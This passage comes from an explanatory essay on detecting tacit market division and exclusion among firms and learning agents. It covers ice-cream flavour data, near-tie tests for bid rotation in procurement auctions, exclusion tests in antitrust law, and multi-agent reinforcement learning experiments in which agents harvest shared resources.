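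Sullivan estimated the weights for flavours by using data from 5,377 supermarkets to calculate what would have happened if a brand had replaced one of its 2013 flavours with one it had sold earlier. There were 741 such swaps for Ben & Jerry's and 832 for Häagen-Dazs. One set of swaps replaced each of Ben & Jerry's ten worst sellers in turn with plain chocolate. Seven of the ten would have raised Ben & Jerry's profit and lowered Häagen-Dazs's.

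These calculations accounted for taste and cost. Sullivan estimated how much shoppers liked each brand's version of each flavour, so the chocolate in the swap was only as popular as Ben & Jerry's chocolate had been. He inferred the cost of a pint from prices and demand, supplemented by data on wages, electricity and fuel.

| Estimates for 2013 | Ben & Jerry's | Häagen-Dazs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on rival's profit, choosing flavours | 1.79 | 1.54 |
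| Weight on rival's profit, setting prices | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Price increase per pint from price collusion | $0.32 (9%) | $0.38 (11%) |

A later article, Sullivan (2020), in *Split Apart*, reports that the brands' flavours grew more different between 2006 and 2013 and that this raised both firms' profits. It also finds that either firm could have increased its variable profit (before fixed costs) by unilaterally changing its 2013 flavours. By the test at the start of this section, self-interest alone would not have maintained the division.

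However, the flavour weights are too large to be credible. Taken literally, they mean each firm cared more about its rival's profit than its own. They also don't fit Sullivan's model, which requires the product of the two firms' weights to be at most 1, because their product is 2.76. Sullivan mostly blames the demand estimates. If Ben & Jerry's began selling butter pecan, many buyers of Häagen-Dazs butter pecan would probably switch, and the estimates capture too little of that. Suppose a flavour swap would earn Ben & Jerry's 10. If the estimated loss to Häagen-Dazs is 6, only a weight above 1.67 can explain why Ben & Jerry's held back, but if the true loss is 12, a weight of 0.83 is enough.

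That error would inflate the weights without making the swaps unprofitable. Sullivan also valued the swaps at the prices actually charged, as if Häagen-Dazs wouldn't have cut its prices in response, and this simplification is more worrying for the test. He says changes in the range of flavours had little effect on prices, so the bias may be small. The evidence that changing flavours would have been profitable is still much better than the evidence on how strongly the firms were colluding.

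### Banning only price collusion

Sullivan also simulated what would happen if the firms could no longer collude. Doing this for every store would have taken too much computing, so he chose one store in one month, the median by profitability.

| Simulated store | Ben & Jerry's flavours | Häagen-Dazs flavours | Change in buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 37 | 29 | |
| No collusion on prices or flavours | 42 | 28 | up $281 |
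| No price collusion, first equilibrium | 15 | 23 | down $196 |
| No price collusion, second equilibrium | 24 | 20 | down $45 |

Without collusion, both brands would sell chocolate and buyers would gain. When the firms could collude only on flavours, they couldn't agree to keep prices high, so they avoided competition by offering fewer and less similar products. This left buyers worse off than when the firms colluded on both flavours and prices.

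Sullivan rightly calls this simulation highly speculative. It assumes that the firms would keep the flavour weights of 1.79 and 1.54 after price collusion had ended, and weights that high exaggerate how far each firm would retreat to protect the other. The $196 may also be a mistake, because it matches to the cent the paper's figure for a different quantity, the total welfare lost to price collusion when flavours stay fixed. It is still plausible that a rule against coordinating prices gives agents more reason to divide products, because an agent with no direct rival has less need to coordinate.

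A study of French mobile operators also found that restricting products can hurt buyers more than raising prices. After a new operator entered the market, the established ones launched cheaper "fighting brands". *Market Entry, Fighting Brands, and Tacit Collusion* (Bourreau, Sun and Verboven, 2021) found that these launches were hard to explain as each operator's best independent choice. They fit better with a tacit understanding to limit variety, so that cheap brands wouldn't take customers from the main ones, which broke down after the entry. Only 18% of consumers' gains came from stronger price competition, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Here too, a check on prices alone would have missed most of the harm, although the operators had been holding products back rather than dividing them.

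### Could hidden entry costs explain the absence?

A defendant can always say that entry costs more than it appears to, and sometimes that is true. If Agent 2 has a discount factor of 0.9, entering A is worth 200 in the first round plus 3,200 over all later rounds. A one-off entry cost above 3,400 would keep even an independent rival out.

But a much smaller cost would help the agents collude. An entry cost of only 200 cancels the first round's gain, so fear of losing B would sustain the split at any discount factor. With costs between 200 and 3,400, an independent Agent 2 would enter, but one that feared retaliation would not. The owners therefore have to show that entry costs more than the entrant would earn over time, not just that it costs something.

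Ice cream makers have such costs, and Kellogg Insight lists those of creating new flavours, distributing them and renting freezer space. Sullivan's swaps avoid most of these, because one flavour takes another's place in the freezer and the brand already has the recipe. Making smooth ice cream isn't hard for a chunky brand either. Sullivan said in a radio report carried by TSPR (2023), "You can't make Coffee Heath Bar Crunch without making coffee ice cream." But the swaps leave out the cost of relaunching and advertising a flavour, and the 2020 article's finding concerns profit before fixed costs. A large enough relaunch cost could still explain some of the missing flavours.

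### Could the brands have lasting advantages?

Sullivan finds profitable swaps even after allowing for the possibility that shoppers prefer Häagen-Dazs for smooth flavours and Ben & Jerry's for chunky ones. But he estimates each flavour's average appeal over the years and stores in which it was on sale. If shoppers had lost interest in Ben & Jerry's chocolate by 2013, or liked it only in some regions, his estimates could overstate what bringing it back would earn. He acknowledges that he didn't allow for regional differences in how people see the brands.

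An advantage can also result from a division. After decades of seeing only chunky pints from Ben & Jerry's, shoppers may not think of it when they want vanilla. The same could happen with agents that improve with practice. Suppose both agents can make A for 50 when Agent 2 leaves, so that returning would earn it 313 in the first round. After a thousand rounds, Agent 1's cost has fallen to 40, while Agent 2's has risen to 70 because its tools and data are out of date. Agent 1 now charges 70, so Agent 2 would earn nothing by returning. The test has to use the costs at the time Agent 2 left as well as the current ones, because a test based only on current costs would miss a division that began as market allocation.

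## What do narrowly decided contests reveal?

Outsiders rarely know an absent agent's costs, so they can rarely test whether it would also stay out if it were acting independently. When rivals bid for contracts, their bids can sometimes reveal that they have divided the market, even without cost data.

Bidding cartels often share out work by bid rotation, in which members take turns winning, or by incumbency, in which each contract goes back to the firm that held it last. Investigators treat both patterns as signs of collusion, but honest competition can produce them too. A builder with a large backlog of recently won work may have to pay overtime to take on more, so it bids higher and a less busy rival wins. A dairy that already delivers to a school knows the route, so it can bid low and keep the contract. Honest bidders may even end up with compact territories. Marshall's *The Impact of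 Delivery Synergies on Bidding* claims that milk processors save a good deal by serving neighboring school districts.

*Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes competition from collusion by comparing bidders that barely won with bidders that barely lost. If the firms are competing, the two groups should have the same average backlog and include the same share of incumbents.

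### Why a near-tie resembles a coin flip

Suppose the lowest bid wins, and an incumbent with low costs bids 100. It wins 80% of auctions because its lowest rival bids more than 100 in that share of them. The incumbent wins by less than 0.1 when the rival bids between 100 and 100.1, and loses by less than 0.1 when the rival bids between 99.9 and 100. These ranges are adjacent and equally wide, so the rival's bid is about equally likely to fall in either. If it falls in the upper range in 2.1% of auctions and the lower range in 2.0%, the incumbent wins 51% of the near-ties.

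More generally, let D(b) be a firm's chance of winning if it bids b. Its chance of winning an auction that is decided by less than ε is

[D(b) − D(b + ε)] / [D(b − ε) − D(b + ε)].

The fraction is the probability of a narrow win divided by the probability of a near-tie. If D decreases smoothly with the bid, the fraction approaches one half as ε shrinks.

A competing firm's own incentives push the odds towards a half. If rivals' bids often fell just below its own, it could win many more contracts by cutting its price slightly. If they rarely fell just above, it could raise its price at almost no risk. A firm that has already chosen its best bid has neither opportunity. In the simplest version of their proof, Kawai and colleagues show that its chance of winning a near-tie is at least

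½ × (k − ε)/k,

where k is the cost of preparing a bid. If preparing a bid costs 2% of the highest price the buyer will accept, and a near-tie means a margin under 0.1% of that price, the chance is at least 47.5%. Only one bidder can win each auction, so bidders' chances can't often be far above a half either.

A cartel's designated loser has no such incentive. It can lose by a hair every year and never cut its price.

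### Why unobserved costs don't spoil the test

This result holds for each bidder given everything it knows when it bids, including its own costs. A low-cost firm wins more often than others, but its bid already reflects its advantage, so it still wins about as many near-ties as it loses. The same is true of a high-cost firm. Pooling data from both kinds of firm can't create a difference between narrow winners and narrow losers, so the researcher doesn't need to know which firms have low costs.

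The researcher doesn't need a perfect measure of backlog either. Leaving out a builder's private work can hide collusion, but it can't make competition look like collusion. The measure must show the firm's backlog as it stood before the auction, because winning adds to it.

The number to estimate is the gap

β = average among narrow losers − average among narrow winners,

as the winning margin shrinks to zero. Under competition β is zero. Rotation makes it positive for backlog, because the losers are busier, and a rule that favours incumbents makes it negative for incumbency. Kawai and colleagues fit one line to the winners and another to the losers, giving the closest contests the most weight, and measure the distance between the lines at a margin of zero. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

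### Milk for Ohio's schools

The method was first tested on a cartel whose members had confessed. In 1993, executives of two dairies admitted rigging bids for school milk in southwestern Ohio, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *Case Study* (2015). The dairies had agreed not to compete with whoever had supplied a school district the year before, and they bid deliberately high so that the incumbent would win. The state sued 13 dairies on behalf of 451 districts, and the case settled before trial. Porter and Zona estimated in *Ohio School Milk Markets* (1999) that collusion had raised prices by about 6.5%.

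Kawai and colleagues compared auctions where every bidder was an accused dairy from the Cincinnati area with auctions where no bidder was. The table leaves out 1983 and 1989, when the cartel broke down.

| | Cartel auctions | Control auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions that incumbents won, when they took part | 86% | 81% |
| Near-ties: how much likelier winners were than losers to be incumbents | 38 points | 7 points (not statistically significant) |
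| Bids in the near-tie analysis | 266 | 2,455 |

The first row would give an investigator little reason to worry. (The 86% is an average of yearly rates, and pooling the auctions gives 84%.) The difference is much larger among near-ties. If each near-tie had been between an incumbent and one challenger, a 38-point gap would mean incumbents won 69% of them.

The estimate for the cartel is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 73 points. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the difference between them isn't statistically significant. The researchers also knew from the confessions to look at incumbency. The Ohio case shows that the test can pick up a real cartel that overall win rates would barely reveal, but it is weak evidence of how often the test would succeed elsewhere.

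### Builders in Japan and Indonesia

Kawai and colleagues then examined about 11,000 construction auctions that 16 municipalities in Japan's Tohoku region held between 2004 and 2018. Nobody had charged the builders with collusion in these auctions. Relative to each firm's own average, narrow losers had won 0.14 standard deviations more work in the previous 90 days than narrow winners. Narrow winners were 18 percentage points more likely to be incumbents.

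Cartels exist to raise prices, so collusion should be more common among high bids. The researchers therefore split the bids at each municipality's median winning bid, measured as a share of the highest price the municipality would accept.

| Gap among near-ties | High bids | Low bids |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day backlog, losers minus winners | 0.24 standard deviations | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Share of incumbents, winners minus losers | 26 points | 32 points |

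The backlog results fit that expectation well, but the incumbency results don't, since the gap among low bids is at least as large and still statistically significant. Kawai and colleagues allow that some of the low bids may be uncompetitive too, and there are no confessions here to settle the question. If some are, the low bids can't serve as a clean comparison for incumbency.

A placebo test adds support. A cartel has to decide who wins but has little reason to care who comes second or third. If a quirk of the data were producing the gaps, similar gaps might appear between bidders that narrowly came second and those that narrowly came third. Kawai and colleagues found no significant gaps there.

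Kawai, Nakabayashi and Shimamoto (2022), in *A Study of Bid-rigging in Procurement Auctions*, applied the backlog test to public contracts in Indonesia, Georgia, Mongolia, Malta and California. In about 9,400 Indonesian public works auctions from 2004 to 2008, narrow losers had significantly larger backlogs than narrow winners. The gap was clear in auctions that the ministry ran through its new electronic system, and smaller and statistically insignificant in paper-based ones. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the electronic auctions were more collusive. But moving procurement online evidently hadn't ended the collusion, which may explain why earlier researchers found no clear fall in prices.

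They also calculated a minimum for how common collusion was. They rescaled backlog to run from 0 to 1, so competitive auctions contribute no gap and collusive ones contribute at most 1. The overall gap therefore can't exceed the collusive share of near-ties. It reached 0.03 for all auctions and 0.05 for electronic ones, which suggests that at least 3% and 5% of near-ties, respectively, were uncompetitive. The true shares are probably higher. For example, if the gap within collusive auctions was 0.2, the collusive share of near-ties across all auctions would be 15%.

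The other four places showed no significant gap, but that doesn't mean they are free of collusion. Georgia's estimate for 60-day backlog was 0.31 on a logarithmic scale, with a confidence interval that reaches 0.71. The Georgian data therefore can't rule out a gap as large as Indonesia's 0.68, which counted as evidence of widespread collusion there. The test also looks for rotation, so it wouldn't detect cartels that don't rotate work.

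### Agents bidding for delivery zones

Suppose software agents bid every week to deliver parcels in each zone of a city, and the lowest bid wins. Last week's winner, the incumbent, already has drivers who know the zone. Over a year there are 2,000 auctions, each between the incumbent and one challenger. The table shows two possible markets, where a near-tie is an auction in which the two bids differ by less than 0.5% of the price.

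| | Agents compete | Agents respect incumbents |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent wins, all auctions | 1,640 of 2,000 (82%) | 1,640 of 2,000 (82%) |
| Incumbent wins, near-ties | 104 of 200 (52%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Gap in incumbency, winners minus losers | 4 points | 50 points |

If each near-tie were a coin flip, incumbents would win about 100 of the 200, give or take 14. A total of 104 is within that range, but 150 is far outside it.

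A real cost advantage still affects who wins when the margin used to define a close auction is wide. Competing incumbents might win 60% of the auctions decided by less than 2%, 55% of those decided by less than 1%, and 52% of those decided by less than 0.5%. An investigator should therefore narrow the margin and check whether the incumbents' advantage fades.

The same method can detect rotation among agents that bid to run computing jobs. The investigator would compare how many hours of work each agent had won in the previous day. Agents that had won more work should win less often overall because their queues are longer, but in near-ties the winners and losers should have won about the same amount. If narrow winners had won an average of 20 hours and narrow losers 30, and the difference persists as the margin shrinks, the agents may be taking turns.

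For either test, the investigator needs the two lowest bids in every auction, the names of the bidders, and a dated record of who won earlier auctions. The investigator also needs about 200 near-ties to have an 80% chance of detecting that incumbents win 60% of them instead of 50%, and more if the same agents' bids are correlated from week to week.

Often only the platform will have this information. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) describes a simulated market in which a language model bids for individual customers and decides which ones to defend or abandon. After each auction, the sellers learn the winner, its offer and its price. A rival that saw only this couldn't run the test, but the market's operator could. These customers care about more than price, so the operator would have to define a near-tie by how close the offers were in overall value to the customer. Kawai and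 colleagues say their method extends to such auctions.

A cruder method is possible when the losing bids are missing. In *Recurrent losers*, Villamil and Kertész (2026) used only the names of bidders and winners in 200,065 Philippine public works contracts. They looked for pairs of firms in which one beat the other more often than it would if every bidder in an auction had an equal chance. They found 8,728 such relationships. In one district office, two firms entered the same 171 auctions, and one won 164 while the other won none.

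That method can't tell a cartel from a cost advantage, as Villamil and Kertész acknowledge. If one delivery agent had lower costs and won 41 of 50 auctions against the same rival, the method would flag the pair, because two agents with equal chances would produce that result less than once in 300,000 tries. The method's results also only partly match official investigations. Two of the three offices that the government had referred for suspected bid rigging were among the twelve where these relationships affected the largest share of auctions, but the third was close to average. The method is more useful for deciding where to request the losing bids than for identifying cartels.

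### When honest agents could fail

The guarantee for honest bidders depends on bidding being costly, but a program can submit a bid for almost nothing. Suppose two agents know that their costs are 40 and 50. The cheaper agent bids just under 50 and the other bids 50, so the cheaper agent wins every auction narrowly. If that agent is also the incumbent, honest competition fails the test as badly as a cartel would. If bidding cost something, the other agent wouldn't enter an auction it was sure to lose. Uncertainty about rivals' bids also helps because it can restore the smooth odds. The simulated market above hides rivals' costs and bids until the agents have made their offers.

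The guarantee also assumes that each agent has found its best bid. An agent that has learned badly might keep losing by 0.1% without ever trying a lower price.

Even among capable bidders, failing the test doesn't prove collusion. Kawai and colleagues count bidding as competitive if it depends only on current conditions, such as costs and backlogs, and if a tiny change in one rival's bid can't drastically change a losing firm's future. Rotation that depends on the threat of a price war violates the second condition, because slightly undercutting the designated winner would start the war. But Kawai and colleagues accept that non-collusive strategies could also violate these conditions.

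*Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) argues that failing a test of this type probably supplies the facts suggesting an agreement that American courts have required since *Twombly*. That seems too strong for learning agents, because two agents that had separately learned to avoid provoking each other's retaliation could fail the test without agreeing on anything.

### How a cartel could pass

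A cartel that knows about the test can keep its losing bids well above the winning one. Ortner and colleagues found signs of this in about 400 auctions from the Japanese city of Tsuchiura, where near-ties were unusually rare. But avoiding near-ties also leaves evidence. If a firm keeps winning at 95 and the next bid is never below 97, it could bid 96 and still win, as a competing firm eventually would. The cartel could instead let incumbents lose some near-ties, but it would have to give some work to higher-cost members and spend more effort coordinating.

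The near-tie test is also harder to turn against an honest firm than a check of whether busy firms win less often. A cartel could manipulate that check by bidding low against an honest outsider whenever the outsider was busy. The outsider's wins would then depend on its backlog, and the authorities might investigate the outsider instead of the cartel. Given enough data, an honest firm that chooses its best bids should pass the near-tie test however its rivals behave.

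None of this helps if the rivals don't bid at all. Ohio's dairies left evidence because they submitted losing bids to make the auctions look competitive. If Agent 1 only sells A and Agent 2 only sells B, they never meet in a contest that either could narrowly lose, and an investigator must again ask whether entering the other's market would have been profitable.

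## When does a division shut outsiders out?

Once Agent 1 is the only seller of A and charges 70, a third agent may want to sell A too. If the newcomer can make a unit for 50, its entry lowers the price to 63.3 and restores the 444 a round that buyers lost in the split. The split therefore does lasting harm only if newcomers stay out.

The members of a division can stop competing with one another, and they can also keep newcomers out. The customers in *Twombly* accused the regional telephone companies of both. Hemphill and Wu (2013), in *Parallel Exclusion*, criticize the Supreme Court for treating the two allegations alike. Exclusion keeps out the newcomers that a high price would attract, and it can also block better products and cheaper methods. If the third agent could make A for 30, its entry would cut the price to 56.7, and keeping it out would cost buyers 978 a round.

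Newcomers may also stay away because the existing sellers are good and cheap. Lawyers and economists use several tests to tell this case apart from exclusion.

### Would an equally efficient newcomer be excluded?

Under this test, conduct is suspect if it would keep out a newcomer whose costs match the incumbent's. Hemphill and Wu describe eight shipping companies that gave customers a 12.5% discount for using only member companies between Northern Europe and Zaire. Suppose a customer's cargo would cost 100 to ship at full rates, and a newcomer has room for a quarter of it. The customer pays 87.5 if it ships everything with the group. If it gives the newcomer that quarter, it loses the discount and pays the group 75 for the rest, so the newcomer can charge at most 12.5 without raising the customer's total bill. If carrying that quarter costs any company 15, even an equally efficient newcomer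 would lose money.

A newcomer with room for half the cargo could charge up to 37.5 for work that costs 30, so it could compete. The result depends heavily on how much business a newcomer can take at first.

The main criticism of the test is that newcomers are often less efficient at first but still bring prices down. Suppose Agent 1 creates an obstacle in A that costs any newcomer 500 a round. A newcomer with Agent 1's unit cost of 40 would earn 800 before paying for the obstacle, so it would still enter, and the obstacle passes the test. A newcomer with a unit cost of 50 would earn only 356 before paying for the obstacle, so it would stay out, and buyers would lose 444. Hemphill and Wu note that exclusion can also keep a newcomer inefficient by denying it the scale it needs to lower its costs.

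### Does the conduct pay only because it excludes?

Suppose the newcomer needs an ingredient that Agent 1 doesn't use. Agent 1 spends 300 a round buying it up, which keeps the newcomer out by raising its unit cost from 50 to 70. Agent 1 then earns 1,800 from A instead of 1,089, so it is 411 better off after the cost of the purchases. If the purchases hadn't kept anyone out, Agent 1 would have lost 300. Its only reason to buy the ingredient is to exclude the newcomer, so the purchases fail the test.

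Critics object that the test can let a small legitimate benefit excuse a large harm. If Agent 1 could resell the ingredient to another industry for 310, the purchases would earn it 10 even if the newcomer entered the market. The purchases would then pass the test, even though buyers would still lose 444.

### Does the conduct raise rivals' costs?

Buyers can lose even if the newcomer survives. Suppose Agent 1 buys less of the ingredient, so the newcomer's cost rises only to 60. The price of A rises from 63.3 to 66.7, and buyers lose 233. Agent 1's profit rises by 333 before counting the cost of the purchases, so the scheme is profitable if they cost less than that.

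The US government accused three big cigarette makers of something similar in the 1940s. Small rivals had been using cheaper tobacco to sell packs for ten cents instead of fourteen, and the big three began buying that tobacco in bulk, though nobody could show that they had used it.

This test is difficult to apply because ordinary competition also raises rivals' costs. A bakery that wins customers with better bread needs more flour, and its orders may push up the price for every other bakery. Krattenmaker and Salop, whose work Hemphill and Wu cite, therefore link the rivals' cost disadvantage to the firm's power to raise its own price. That link is sensible but harder to prove, because it requires estimating what buyers would otherwise have paid.

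### When several incumbents exclude without agreeing

The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the cigarette makers even though they apparently had no explicit agreement. Hemphill and Wu call such conduct parallel exclusion, in which several firms protect their position by blocking or slowing rivals.

Their leading example is Visa and MasterCard. In 1991 Visa barred its member banks from issuing rival cards such as American Express, and MasterCard adopted a similar rule several years later. Together the two handled over 70% of transactions, so few banks could do without them. Some MasterCard managers had argued for continuing to allow rival cards, because banks that wanted to issue American Express cards might then leave Visa.

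Hemphill and Wu argue that exclusion is usually easier to sustain than a high price. A firm either deals with the newcomer or doesn't, its rivals can see which, and it can't easily reverse a decision to let the newcomer in. But they concede that much the same banks owned both Visa and MasterCard, which may have given MasterCard less reason to take business from Visa. Exclusion can break down. Google's Android software threatened mobile carriers' income from calls, but T-Mobile, the weakest of the four big US carriers, adopted it to gain an advantage, and the others followed.

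A divided market removes that temptation. MasterCard could have used American Express to take customers from Visa, but a firm with a region or product to itself has no rival there. Each regional telephone company therefore had its own reason to obstruct newcomers, whatever its neighbours did. The split puts Agents 1 and 2 in the same position. Each would pay up to 711 a round to keep a newcomer with a cost of 50 out of its own product, even if the other did nothing.

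An agent that excludes a newcomer from its own product can also protect the other agent. Suppose the newcomer has fixed costs of 500 a round and would earn 356 from each product before paying them. It would make a profit of 211 by selling both. If Agent 1 blocks it from A, it would lose 144 by selling only B, so it stays out of both. An investigator looking for an agreement between Agents 1 and 2 to exclude the newcomer might find none.

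Hemphill and Wu would treat harmful parallel exclusion as monopolization, an offence that American law normally applies to one dominant firm. A plaintiff would have to show that the firms followed the same practice, together held monopoly power and harmed competition, and the firms could offer a justification. This approach suits learning agents better than searching for messages between them. But it would extend the law, since some courts have required an agreement among the excluding firms.

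The chance to justify exclusion matters because some exclusion is useful. A Wi-Fi standard shuts out devices that don't follow it, but it lets a newcomer make a router without making the laptops that connect to it.

### Twelve agents and a field of apples

Keeping others out can also protect a resource that everyone would otherwise use up. This kind of exclusion emerged in an early experiment with learning agents. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained 12 agents, each to maximize its own reward, in a game now known as Harvest. An agent earns one point for each apple it picks, and apples grow back faster where more remain.

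| Apples within two squares | Chance that an apple regrows in each step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

A patch that the agents pick bare stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps. An agent that leaves the last apples for later may lose them to another agent.

Agents can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from play for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change anyone's score, but the agent that fires loses time it could have spent picking.

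Perolat and colleagues used four measures:

- **Efficiency** is the group's total harvest per step.
- **Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 if all the agents gather the same amount and 1/12 if one of the twelve gathers everything.
- **Sustainability** is the average step at which agents pick their apples. Steady picking throughout the game gives about 500, and a lower number means that the apples ran out early.
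- **Peace** is the average number of agents in play, up to 12.

The agents did well at first because they moved at random and picked apples slowly. After about 900 games, they picked well enough to strip the field. At the worst point, they gathered less than half as much as they had at the start, and the apples were gone about halfway through each game. From about game 1,500, they learned to remove one another with a beam. The games became less peaceful, but efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels because fewer agents were picking at any moment. When the researchers disabled the beam, sustainability ended up considerably lower.

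### How territories formed

Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents to see whether it would claim land. That agent learned to guard part of the map, kept the apples there growing, and gathered more than the others while moving less. The other eleven mostly stripped the rest of the map of apples.

The researchers then gave all twelve agents the beam and built maps with four regions. On one map, walls left each region a single entrance. A second map had the same apples but two more entrances per region, and a third had no interior walls. Outcomes were less equal where regions were easier to defend, though the paper shows this only in charts, without exact values. On the single-entrance map, the agent that first learned to keep others out earned far more than the rest until they caught up. On a fourth map, where one region was more fertile than the others, the other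 agents never caught up.

Perolat and colleagues compared these maps on equality but not on total harvest. The evidence that exclusion saved apples comes from the open map and from the case where only one agent had the beam.

### Applying the tests to the apple field

The agent that guards a territory fails all three exclusion tests. The agents it shuts out can pick apples as well as it can. Firing the beam gives no reward by itself, so the guarding agent benefits only by removing others. The removed agents lose 25 steps each time and are left to search poorer ground.

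Even so, the exclusion may increase the total harvest, because picking too many apples now means fewer later. In the market for A, selling a unit today doesn't make the next one harder to produce, so keeping a newcomer out preserves nothing and reduces output from 73.3 units to 60. A firm that defends exclusion as conservation therefore has to identify the stock that open access would deplete.

Some invented figures for the twelve agents show what is at stake.

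| Who may pick | Total harvest | Owner | Each other agent | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, without limit | 60 | None | 5 | 1 |
| One agent owns the best region | 90 | 57 | 3 | 0.45 |
| Everyone, up to a quota | 108 | None | 9 | 1 |

Ownership raises the harvest by half but leaves eleven of the twelve agents worse off than under open access. Whether that counts as efficient depends on whose gains matter. If someone can enforce a limit, ownership has to be compared with the quota.

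### Owners or access rules?

The argument for ownership is that owners suffer the consequences of their own overuse, since an agent that strips its own patch has nothing to pick later. When Perolat and colleagues trained one agent alone, it learned a nearly optimal way of picking. Fishing communities have also divided waters into territories, and people in laboratory versions of the game have done the same. Ownership also removes the need to set or enforce a limit for the whole group.

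But agents may exclude more than the resource requires. Perolat and colleagues simulated mixed groups and found that each agent always did better by firing the beam, so in equilibrium all twelve fired it, even though the average harvest was highest when only five did.

Later work has tried other ways to protect the resource. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, found that a shared signal widened by an average of 46% the range of conditions in which learning agents could sustain a resource. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), a trained program divided a common pool among human players. It temporarily gave less to those who didn't contribute, and the players ended up with roughly equal gains.

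In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) returned to Harvest with ten agents and gave them reputations. Agents lost reputation for taking one of the last apples in view and gained it for leaving one. Average harvests rose from about 50 apples per agent to more than 110, although no agent was assigned a territory. When every agent shared its opinions with the whole group, the harvest was highest but equality was lower, possibly because agents with bad reputations were repeatedly removed. Sharing opinions only with nearby agents kept most of the gain without the loss of equality.

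Reputation is a promising alternative to ownership, but Wu and Silva had to add it to the agents' reward, making a perfect reputation worth as much as an apple at each step. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of reputation, because their agents without it never recovered after stripping the field, whereas the agents in Perolat and colleagues' study eventually did.

Simulated populations can also develop shared ownership. In Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth (2026), *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism*, agents inherited rules or copied them from larger neighbours. When resources were local, 98% of populations survived all 1,000 steps. Most agents came to share access within groups and monitor how much members took. Defending a private patch against all other agents died out as a strategy. When all agents drew on one global pool, the population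 always collapsed.

Those groups shared among their members but still fought off outsiders. Membership could change, however, because an agent could acquire a group's marker by copying a neighbour.

Survival figures don't always show who has been shut out. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five language-model agents shared a simulated fishery and voted on laws, which could limit catches, redistribute savings or exile a member. In the harshest version, the lake could eventually supply only 28 units a round, while the five agents needed 35. In 2.5% of runs, they completed the game without anyone starving. Either a starting reserve of 100 units or longer reasoning by the agents raised that share to 27.5%.

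Of the 11 successful groups with a reserve, 10 kept all five members, while all 11 successful groups with longer reasoning had removed someone. A reserve of 100 covers a shortfall of 7 per round for 14 rounds, two more than the game lasted, so Rehm's agents could have avoided exile if they had fished carefully and shared the reserve.

Permanent ownership is easiest to defend where nobody can monitor use or enforce a limit. The operator of a shared data service or computing cluster can usually do both, by counting each agent's requests and capping them. An incumbent that wants to keep newcomers off such a service should have to show why a cap that applies equally to incumbents and newcomers wouldn't protect the service.

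## What can be tested on agents that cannot be tested on firms?

An investigator who has copies of two software agents can save the market in round 30, change one thing, and let the changed and unchanged copies run from there. Nobody can do this with the American telephone companies to find out whether they would have entered each other's regions if they had expected no retaliation. Tran and Yu gave both copies the same random draws so that any difference between them would come from the change. Unchanged copies gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of calls when the researchers hosted the model, but in only 23% to 45% through OpenAI's interface, which makes the comparison noisier.

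Suppose the investigator finds Agent 1 selling 60 units of A at 70 and Agent 2 selling 60 units of B at 70. In each market, the absent agent's unit cost may be 75, which is too high for it to enter profitably. Or it may be 50, and the agent stays out because it expects retaliation or never learned that the other product is profitable.

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, objected to much of the research on algorithmic collusion on the grounds that seemingly collusive behaviour could come from too little exploration rather than clever strategy. They showed this with learning programs that operate batteries, which, without communicating, quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. A program that stops experimenting early can get stuck with a high price, or with one product, because it never found out what else would be profitable.

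The table shows what each explanation predicts for five interventions.

| Intervention | If costs keep the agents apart | If fear of retaliation does | If they never learned | Run so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give both agents a cost of 40 for both products | Both sell both, and prices fall to 60 | Split lasts if the agents are patient enough | Split lasts | Only with equal costs from the first round |
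| Swap the agents' costs | They trade products | They trade products or start competing | Each keeps its old product | Proposal |
| Force Agent 2 to sell A for one round | Agent 1 stays out of B | Agent 1 enters B | Agent 1 stays out of B, and Agent 2 may stay in A | For prices and bids; for entry, a proposal |
| Remove the memory of past rounds | Split lasts | Split breaks down | Depends on where the mistake is stored | For prices; for a split, a proposal |
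| Replace Agent 2 with a newcomer that maximizes immediate profit | Newcomer stays out of A | Newcomer enters A, and Agent 1 enters B | Newcomer enters A, and Agent 1 stays out of B | Similar replacements for prices; for a split, a proposal |

The predictions about costs assume that the agents can detect a new cost and adapt to it. A language model can read its costs in the prompt. A program that has stopped learning and never took its cost as an input would behave the same way after the change, whether the agents had divided the market through efficient specialization or harmful allocation.

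### Changing the costs

The equal-cost runs by Lin and colleagues, where cost couldn't explain the splits, come closest to this test. Equalizing costs after a split has formed would test the agents that formed it, but it would also make a collusive split harder to sustain, raising the minimum discount factor required from 0.36 to 0.69. Colluding agents with a discount factor of 0.5 would therefore start competing after the change, just as honest specialists would. The investigator could conclude that cost wasn't sustaining the split if it survived, but would learn much less if it dissolved.

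Swapping the costs is better at detecting agents that never learned. Suppose each agent had a cost of 40 for the product it sells and 50 for the other, and these costs are now reversed. If both agents keep their current products, each charges 75, sells 50 units and earns 1,250 a round. Each would earn 1,444 under ordinary competition, so the threat of it no longer gives them a reason to stay. Colluding agents would do best to switch to each other's products, which would bring each of them back to 1,800, and honest specialists would switch too. Agents that do nothing are probably not paying attention to the other product, unless they fear something harsher than ordinary competition, such as a rival that floods the market at a loss.

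### Forcing an agent to break the pattern

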